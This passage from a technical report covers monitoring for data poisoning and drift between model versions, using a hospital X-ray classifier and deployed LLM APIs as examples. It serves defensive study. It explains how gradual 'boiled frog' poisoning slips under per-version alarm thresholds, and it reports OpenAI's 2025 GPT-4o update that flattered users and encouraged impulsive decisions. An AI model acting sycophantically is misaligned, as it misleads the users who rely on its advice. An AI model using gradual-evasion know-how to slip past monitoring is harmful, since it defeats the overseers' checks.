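These figures mostly describe new products, whose training methods changed as well as their data. Retraining the same model on slightly different data should usually cause smaller differences, but random variation alone can still matter. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five fine-tunings that differed only in their random seed.

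### Setting a threshold from clean retraining

Afdideh and colleagues call for a measurement of normal disagreement before anyone relies on comparing versions. A hospital could make one as follows:

1. Take training data that staff trust and train 20 versions, arranged in ten pairs. Using each version only once keeps the pairs independent.
2. In each pair, leave a randomly chosen month's worth of X-rays out of one version's data, so that the pair differs about as much as two successive monthly versions. Cormier and colleagues used random changes of this kind to imitate future updates, though their aim was to reduce churn.
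3. Record how often the two versions in each pair disagree in every region.
4. Set each region's alarm level above the spread of its ten results.

Suppose the hospital monitors 200 regions with about 500 X-rays each. In the children's region, disagreement averages 5% over the ten pairs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. If the hospital retrains monthly, it makes 2,400 regional comparisons a year. The table gives the expected number of false alarms if the alarm threshold is the same number of standard deviations in every region and disagreement follows a bell curve.

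| Alarm level for children | Standard deviations above average | False alarms a year, if the average and spread are known exactly | False alarms a year, if both come from ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2 | 55 | 107 |
| 8% | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| 9% | 4 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10% | 5 | almost 0 | 1 |

Ten pairs are few, so the estimated spread will be much too small in some regions, and those regions will keep triggering alarms. The estimate is even less reliable with fewer retrainings. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tunings of a 35-billion-parameter model gave a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation of 2.3 to 27.7.

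Staff can retrain fewer times if they pool the estimates of spread across similar regions while keeping a separate average for each. With a well-estimated spread, an alarm level of 8.5% for children would give about one false alarm a year over all 200 regions. Updates from previous months can also count towards the record if staff are confident that they were clean.

With the alarm level at 10%, a sudden attack that raised the error on children's X-rays by 50 points would be unmistakable, and a six-point rise would usually trigger an alarm. A developer could afford to train 20 extra versions of an X-ray classifier, but not of a large language model. For a language model, the developer would have to repeat only the final fine-tuning, which leaves out variation from earlier training.

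The hospital could also use the old version's confidence. On exam questions, Sheng and Lu found that right answers were more likely to become wrong when the old model had been unsure of them, but this pattern was weaker for mathematics and weaker still for code. Where the pattern holds, a changed answer on an X-ray is more suspicious if the old version was confident than if the case was borderline. Staff could count changes to confident answers separately and compare them with the normal rate for such changes.

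### Damage spread over many updates

An attacker can add a little poison at each retraining, so comparing each version only with its predecessor is a poor defence. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) calls this gradual poisoning the "boiled frog" attack and cites work by Rubinstein and colleagues on systems that detect anomalies in network traffic.

If poison raises the error rate on children's X-rays by two percentage points a month, successive versions disagree on about 7% of those X-rays, compared with 5% normally. This would not set off the alarm, which has a threshold of 10%.

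| Month | Disagreement with last month's version | Total rise in children's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 2 points |
| 3 | 7% | 6 points |
| 6 | 7% | 12 points |
| 12 | 7% | 24 points |

Random variation might push one month above 10%, but the year will most likely pass without an alarm. By the end of it, the classifier gets about a third of children's X-rays wrong, up from a tenth.

The hospital could compare every new version with a fixed reference version from before the attack, so that each comparison includes all the damage so far. Legitimate changes also accumulate, so the alarm level has to allow for them. If clean versions a year apart disagree on 10% of children's X-rays, with a standard deviation of two points, the alarm level after a year is 20%. The poisoned version would disagree with the reference on about 34% of these X-rays. If the normal level and spread grow steadily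 over the year, this comparison raises an alarm in the third or fourth month.

Legitimate changes may add up to less than the sum of the single steps between versions. Xu and Wu found that 13.2% of knowledge questions changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and 12.0% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15.6% from GPT-5.4 to Sol, because some changes cancelled out. On 100 hard mathematics problems, the direct comparison showed fewer changes than either single step. The effects of poison that stays in the archive do not tend to cancel in this way, which favours using an old version as the reference. That version must be clean and still run on current software.

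Comparing each new version with those from one, three, six and twelve months earlier detects both sudden and slow damage and helps to date it. If the new version agrees normally with the three-month-old version but not with the six-month-old one, most of the change probably happened between those two versions. Using four earlier versions instead of one raises the number of comparisons from 2,400 to 9,600 a year. Even if staff know the normal rates exactly, the threshold then has to rise from about 3.3 to 3.7 standard errors to keep the same number of false alarms, which seems a small disadvantage.

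**A cumulative-sum test.** This test keeps a running total of small excesses over time. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) gives the formula, for a different kind of monitoring:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + *S*ₜ − *μ*₀ − *δ*/2)

Here *S*ₜ is this month's disagreement, *μ*₀ is the normal level and *δ* is the size of increase that staff want to detect. If *μ*₀ is 5 and *δ* is 2, a normal month lowers the total by one point on average, but the total never drops below zero. In the attack, each month adds 7 − 5 − 1 = 1 point. If the alarm level is 5 points, the test raises an alarm in about the sixth month, after 12 points of damage.

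The only old model the test needs is last month's, but the test accumulates small errors in the estimated normal level along with the damage. By a standard approximation, the 200 regions would together produce one false alarm in almost 50 years if every estimate were exactly right. They would produce two or three a year if every true level were half a point higher than its estimate, and about 60 a year if it were a full point higher. The test also misses damage that grows more slowly than the allowance of *δ*/2 a month.

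*KAISEN* (2026) shows the trade-off between detection and false alarms in tests on clinical risk models for 16 diseases, each with an artificial shift partway through. At the lowest of three alarm levels, a cumulative-sum test detected the shift in 41 of 48 runs and raised a false alarm about every 10 monitoring periods. At the highest level, it detected the shift in 38 runs and raised a false alarm about every 52 periods. With monthly monitoring of 200 regions, even the lower rate would produce about 46 false alarms a year.

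The alarm level also has to suit how long monitoring lasts. In *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), cumulative-sum thresholds set for 5,000 queries exceeded their false-alarm limit when monitoring ran to 20,000. *WATCH* (2025) describes an alternative that guarantees a minimum average time between false alarms, which suits a hospital that plans to monitor indefinitely.

For most hospitals, comparing against both last month's version and one old, trusted version seems the best starting point. It is simple, and in this example it detects the slow attack sooner than the cumulative-sum test. That test is easy to add once staff have a good record of normal churn.

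### Possible causes of a regional alarm

An alarm that passes all these tests shows only that the model has changed unusually in one region. Suppose chance produces one alarm a year and legitimate changes produce three more. If attacks happen once every 20 years and trigger an alarm 80% of the time, about one alarm in 100 comes from an attack. Nobody knows the real rate of attacks, but staff should expect most alarms to have another cause.

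Drift is one reason clean versions differ, because the new version has also learned from the newest patients. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, list changes that can affect models built on laboratory results, including new reagent batches, analysers, patient groups and coding practices. Many of these changes affect only one clinic or one kind of patient.

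Software faults can also affect only one region of inputs. For example, a program that misreads files from one scanner would damage the answers for that scanner alone. Sometimes only the format of the model's answers has changed. When Xu and Wu tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol followed instructions, its score was 3.9 points below GPT-5.5's under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points below when the scoring ignored small differences in format.

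Other changes are deliberate. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from a language model's training data to limit misuse, and the new model scores 80% on a hacking test instead of the 90% it would have scored otherwise. If the previous model scored 30%, comparing the two released models would show only a 50-point gain. Rapid improvement between versions could hide poisoning in the same way. Detecting it would require comparing the new model with a version that had the same improvements but was trained without the suspect data.

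Finally, the new version may simply be better, for example after the hospital adds well-labelled children's X-rays.

### Checks that separate the causes

Staff should check the software first, because that is the quickest check. They can run the old model in the new software and the new model in the old software. If the outputs change with the software and not with the model, something in the program around the model has changed. Each of the possible causes tends to give a different set of results across the checks.

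| Cause | Radiologists' reading of the disputed X-rays | Retraining without the newest data | Origin of the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | New version usually wrong | Difference usually disappears | Altered labels or files, perhaps with a common source |
| New patients or practices | Either version may be right | Difference disappears | Many ordinary sources |
| Fault in the training software | New version usually wrong | Difference remains | Nothing unusual |
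| Intended change | As the developers planned | Depends on the change | A recorded decision |
| Better training data | New version usually right | Difference disappears | Good new examples |

**Labeling a sample from the region can show which version is more accurate there.** Radiologists read some of the disputed X-rays without knowing which version gave which answer. The more one-sided the result, the fewer X-rays they need to read. Cormier and colleagues calculate that one version must be right on at least 9 of 10 disagreements, 59 of 100 or 527 of 1,000 to be significantly better. In the slow attack, a year-old reference would be right on about 85% of the disputed children's X-rays, so reading 20 would usually be enough.

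This is the most urgent check. It shows whether the change is an improvement or does harm. If the new version is clearly worse for children, the hospital should keep using the old one, whatever the cause.

If disagreement returns to normal in several retrainings without the latest month's data, something in that data caused the change. One retraining isn't enough because results vary randomly. Staff can then narrow the search by removing half of the new data at a time. If one of 16 sources is responsible, four rounds will identify it, which takes 12 retrainings at three per round.

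If the difference remains after the newest batch is left out of training, the cause may be the training software or older data. The difference can disappear even when the newest batch is harmless, because clean data can activate older poison, as in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. Staff should therefore also try leaving out older batches while keeping the newest one.

Influence methods estimate how much the model's answer to one input would change if a training example were missing. If the new version wrongly calls a child's X-ray healthy, these methods rank the training X-rays by how much each pushed the answer towards "no finding". A substitute that needs less computation is to look up the most similar training X-rays and check their labels.

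Either list can contain unpoisoned examples, since a rare but correctly labelled X-ray may have a strong influence. Jagielski and colleagues got inconsistent results when they removed influential examples automatically. Here radiologists use the list only to decide which 50 or 100 X-rays to read first, so mistakes in the ranking matter less.

Li and Plebani recommend that every clinical release have a locked model version and a record of the exact data and software used to build it. Staff can use this record to check whether the suspect X-rays came from the same clinic, upload or user account, and whether their labels match the radiologists' original reports. Without it, staff may be unable to determine what data the model was trained on.

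False labels that share a source may come from a mistake rather than an attack. A clinic that enters the wrong diagnosis code for every child with pneumonia would produce the same false labels, and the same damaged model, as a malicious insider. Only evidence about people's actions, such as access logs that show who changed the labels and when, can show which happened. The hospital can withdraw the version, correct the labels and retrain before it finds out.

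## Deployed systems: observed changes, incidents and current practice

A hospital that trains its own classifier knows when the model changes and can rerun an old version, but a company that rents a language model usually can't do either. The company sends prompts to an endpoint, an online address where a provider runs one named model, and sees only the replies. Researchers have built cheap tests that detect from outside whether the model behind an endpoint has changed. These tests have found dozens of suspected changes, but they seldom show which inputs were affected or why the model changed.

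### Tracking a single token

The cheapest test sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, rely on the fact that some providers also return the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens. These numbers fluctuate between requests even if the model stays the same, partly because the provider processes each request together with other customers' requests. The test allows for this as follows:

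1. Collect a batch of replies from before a given time and another from after it. The laboratory experiments used 10 replies per batch.
2. Average each token's log probability within each batch.
3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.
4. Shuffle the replies between the batches to see whether chance could produce a difference this large.

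If a token's average log probability drops from −0.69 to −0.80, its probability has dropped from 50% to 45%. A tester can detect such a change from ten sets of probabilities, but hardly ever from ten sampled words.

The one-letter prompt "x" is enough to detect a change because training usually adjusts all of a model's weights, so training on any subject slightly changes the response. Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered variants of each of five small open models and measured how well the test distinguished them from the originals. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a set of 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for the kernel test of Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the kernel test. The test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but low-rank fine-tuning was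 much harder to detect.

The team then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025 and flagged 37 suspected changes. That is about one change per endpoint every 14 months. To avoid false alarms, they flagged a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms, so they probably missed small changes.

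Nobody outside the providers knows which of the 37 suspected changes were real. When Chauvin and colleagues asked about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. At one endpoint, the probabilities had stayed the same and only the text attached to them had changed, probably because of a harmless change in how the software splits text into tokens.

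Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, which customers might expect to be more stable. About four fifths of the monitored endpoints served such models, so the difference from closed models is smaller than it looks.

### Inputs on which a model is undecided

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method for detecting model changes that needs only the text of the reply. The team developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities.

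B3IT sets the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks tokens, to zero, so the model always picks the most likely token. A small change to the model doesn't affect the reply if one token is clearly ahead. But if two tokens are almost tied, random fluctuations determine which one the model picks, and even a tiny change to the model can put one of them permanently ahead. The researchers call prompts that produce these near-ties border inputs. B3IT finds them by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer.

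Suppose a model answers a border input with "The" half of the time and "A" the other half, but after an update it always answers "The". If the model hadn't changed, three new replies would all match one time in four, but this would happen on all five of five independent border inputs only about one time in 1,000. In laboratory tests, B3IT reached an ROC-AUC of 0.90, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 and reached 0.88.

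The researchers monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, a redirect of requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion. Two other changes may be related to another redirect in the same changelog. The eight changes would amount to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, almost three times the rate in the earlier study, but the two studies used different endpoints and alarm thresholds.

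Both methods suit endpoints advertised as serving a fixed version, because any lasting change there is unexpected. They could reveal that somebody had replaced the model with a poisoned one. They would be of little use to the hospital, whose classifier is supposed to change every month, because clean retraining alters the response to "x" and breaks ties just as poisoning does.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

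Customers can learn more if they have a trusted copy of the model to compare with. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test for this situation, which limits it to models with public weights:

1. Send an ordinary user's prompt to the service once and to the trusted copy 100 times.
2. Score each answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens its words are, using the average logarithm of their ranks.
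3. Note where the service's answer falls among the 100 others, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat this with 100 prompts and test whether the positions are spread evenly.

If the service runs the same model as the trusted copy, its answers are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. If it runs a model whose answers the trusted copy would rarely produce, their positions cluster near 1.

The test raised an alarm in 9% of repeated trials when the same Llama model ran on a different type of chip, not far above the intended 5%. It raised an alarm in 96% and 99% of trials for two commercial providers' versions of the model. It was less easily misled by formatting than the kernel test, which reported a difference every time for one Mistral service because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. When the researchers restored the space, the kernel test's rate dropped to 21%.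 Neither test could reliably detect models that a provider had compressed only slightly, to 8 bits per weight.

The test's detection rate also depended on the subject of the prompts. In a simulation, a provider secretly replaced some of a Gemma model's answers with those of a more heavily compressed copy. Averaged over all possible shares of replaced answers, the test detected the replacement 39% of the time with general conversation, 30% with mathematics and 14% with code. A customer who tested only with code could easily miss a change that affects every subject.

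Zhu and colleagues did not search for regions, but a customer could easily adapt their test to do so by grouping the prompts by topic and checking the positions within each group. Testing 1,000 topics with 100 prompts each would take 100,000 answers from the service and 10 million from the trusted copy, and correcting for multiple tests would require still more.

### The dispute over GPT-4

Knowing where two model versions differ can still lead to the wrong conclusion if the test questions are badly chosen. In 2023, Gizmodo reported that GPT-4 had gone from recognising prime numbers nearly every time to doing so only 2.4% of the time. The figure came from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the model's March and June versions by asking both whether each of 500 numbers was prime. All 500 were prime, so the test could not distinguish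 a reduced ability to recognise primes from a greater tendency to answer no.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version almost always called these prime too, while the June version almost always called them composite. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that both versions were mostly guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

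Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own. In the revised paper, the March version correctly classified 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites. The June version correctly classified 2% of the primes and nearly all the composites. Overall accuracy therefore depends on the proportion of primes in the test.

| Share of primes in the test | March version | June version | Change |
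|---|---|---|---|
| All (original test) | 98% | 2% | −95 points |
| Half (revised test) | 84% | 51% | −33 points |
| 11%, as in random numbers from 1,000 to 20,000 | 73% | 89% | +16 points |

The last row combines the results for primes and composites in their natural proportions. If the test had used random numbers, newspapers could have reported that GPT-4 had improved.

Kapoor and Narayanan made their test harder by excluding composites with a factor below 30, so the March version's 70% on composites need not contradict their result. Only about 5% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are that hard. About two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5, so calling those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as the March version. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a shortcut, but its score is not good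 evidence that it could do more.

The model's behaviour did change, though, in ways that could break a customer's software. Although the prompt asked the model to think step by step, its average reply shrank from 638 characters in March to 4 in June. This instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 60% to 84% but made no difference to the June version. Chen and colleagues also found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Kapoor and Narayanan objected that the new version had merely added text around the code, and that the test did not check whether the code was correct.

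According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI acknowledged that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most metrics had improved.

A hospital's monitoring set could have the same flaw as the original test. If every child in the set had pneumonia, a new version that reported pneumonia for every child would make no errors on those children. The set needs examples of every correct answer in each region, and staff should check false positives and false negatives separately, as BaFFLe's clients check the errors for each class.

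### A flattering update that users liked

Company accounts of failed updates show how well ordinary release tests catch real faults. The following cases involved no attacker, but a poisoned update would have to pass the same kinds of test.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

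The routine evaluations generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update. Two days of monitoring, including feedback from users, showed that this had been a mistake. The company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

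OpenAI had compared the two versions with real users before the release. The comparison failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, so its tests may no longer have covered what users were asking.

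A regional comparison might have helped if it had included enough conversations about personal decisions. It would probably have shown a large difference between the versions in those conversations, and reviewers could have read the answers that changed. But reviewers who only asked which answer a user would prefer might still have approved the update.

### Faults outside the model

Anthropic had a different problem later that year. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models:

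- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, on August 31, after a routine change to how the company distributed requests.
- From August 25, a faulty setting occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. A few users who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.
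- A software change in late August exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The likeliest next token sometimes dropped out of consideration altogether.

Anthropic's evaluations did not show the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users' complaints exposed the problem, but at first they were hard to tell from the usual complaints. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The company finished fixing its own service in mid-September, about six weeks after the first fault appeared.

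Averaging helps to explain the delay. Even if the first fault had ruined every answer it affected, it would initially have lowered an average score by only 0.8 points. Grouping prompts by topic would not have helped much, because the affected requests had the server in common. Comparing scores by server would have shown a larger drop on the affected servers. The fault also affected some users much more than others, because a conversation that reached the wrong server tended to stay there.

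Comparing two stored versions of a model in a test environment could easily miss such faults. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that customers use. A hospital could do something similar by sending a few known X-rays through its live system every day.

Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026 with Claude Code, its programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes in March and April. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another told the model to keep its answers short. The third was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later step, so the model kept losing the record of why it had done things.

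Neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the problems at first. An automated test that works through a task without a break would never trigger the third fault, which required a session to sit idle for an hour. The instruction to write short answers had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers later removed lines from the instructions and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. If that means three percentage points, and normal variation changes 5% of results, an 80% chance of detecting the drop would require about 550 test tasks by the power formula used earlier.

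### A habit that grew over several versions

Some changes build up over several versions without failing any test. *Where the goblins came from* reports that OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The habit was harmless, but its spread resembles the slow attack described earlier because each version differed only a little from the one before.

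A reward used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality caused the goblin mentions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was therefore almost 80 times that of all other responses. A feedback loop in training then spread the mentions to other settings.

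The newsletter Learn AI Repeat's *ChatGPT goblins* reports that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, goblin mentions rose by 3,881% in the Nerdy setting and by 64% in the default setting, and fell in the Efficient and Professional settings. Someone who monitored only the default setting might have dismissed the rise as a quirk, while comparing settings would have revealed its source. However, that comparison would have required counting uses of the word "goblin", which nobody had a reason to do beforehand.

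### Attacks on live systems

Spammers have tried to poison Gmail's spam filter, which learns partly from users' reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes these attempts first-hand. Groups of spammers reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the retrained filter would let such emails through. Gmail faced at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

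Bursztein recommends limiting how much any one user or small group can contribute to the training data. Bursztein also recommends comparing each new classifier with the previous one, for example in a "dark launch", in which the new classifier processes live traffic without affecting what users see. Engineers compare both classifiers' outputs on the same emails. This is essentially the method proposed for the hospital, except that it doesn't divide the inputs into regions.

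Comparing filter versions by region would suit this problem well because a spammer mainly wants one kind of email to get through. Engineers could group emails by sender, linked website or similar wording and look for groups that the new filter blocks much less often than the old one. But Bursztein does not say whether comparing classifiers exposed any of the four attempts, or whether any succeeded. A flood of false reports may also be easy to notice in the incoming data before retraining.

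Other public cases provide even less information about comparing model versions. InfoQ cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and soon produced racist posts. It also describes an antisemitic group that uploaded mislabelled pictures so that Google's image search returned portable ovens for one query about baby strollers. The damage to the search results was confined to a very small region of inputs, and Google's automatic checks missed it. However, false search results do not necessarily mean that a model has learned anything false.

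AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports on a Reddit community founded in January that had 46,000 followers by August. Such groups post false stories for AI systems to pick up, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary can repeat a false claim from a web page without any change to the model. In that case, two versions of the model would produce the same false answer from the same page, so comparing their outputs would show no difference.

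None of these accounts describes an attack that was found by comparing model versions. This is only weak evidence against the method, because a company that catches a poisoned model before release has little reason to announce it. But the evidence for the method still comes from experiments and from faults that no attacker caused.

### What current guidance asks for

Industry guidance already includes several parts of the method. The fullest version, Amazon Web Services' *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, recommends comparing each new model with previous versions on consistent test sets before release, and looking for unexpected changes, "especially degradations in specific areas". It also recommends keeping old versions of both data and models so that developers can go back to a good one. The old models can also serve as references for the comparison.

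| Guidance | Trusted test set | Comparison with earlier versions | Results by region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursztein | Yes, with known attacks and normal content | Yes, on the same traffic | Not requested |
| AWS | Yes, the same sets for each version | Yes, before release | Partly, as "specific areas" |
| InfoQ | Yes, with trusted examples and specially designed test cases | Not requested | Not requested |

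AWS comes closest to asking for results by input region, but it doesn't explain how to choose the regions, how many test inputs each one needs or how large a difference should stop a release. A hospital could meet the requirement by reporting a single figure for all children, even if an attack affected only newborns. The untested medical proposals described earlier, including the one for AEGIS, do call for comparisons by patient group.

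OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed their procedures after having problems. OpenAI says it will now block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. Anthropic says it will run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's standing instructions, and will introduce riskier changes gradually. These measures widen the range of behaviour that the companies test, but neither company promises a minimum number of test cases for each topic or group of users. The tests could therefore still include too few cases from a small region to show any damage there.
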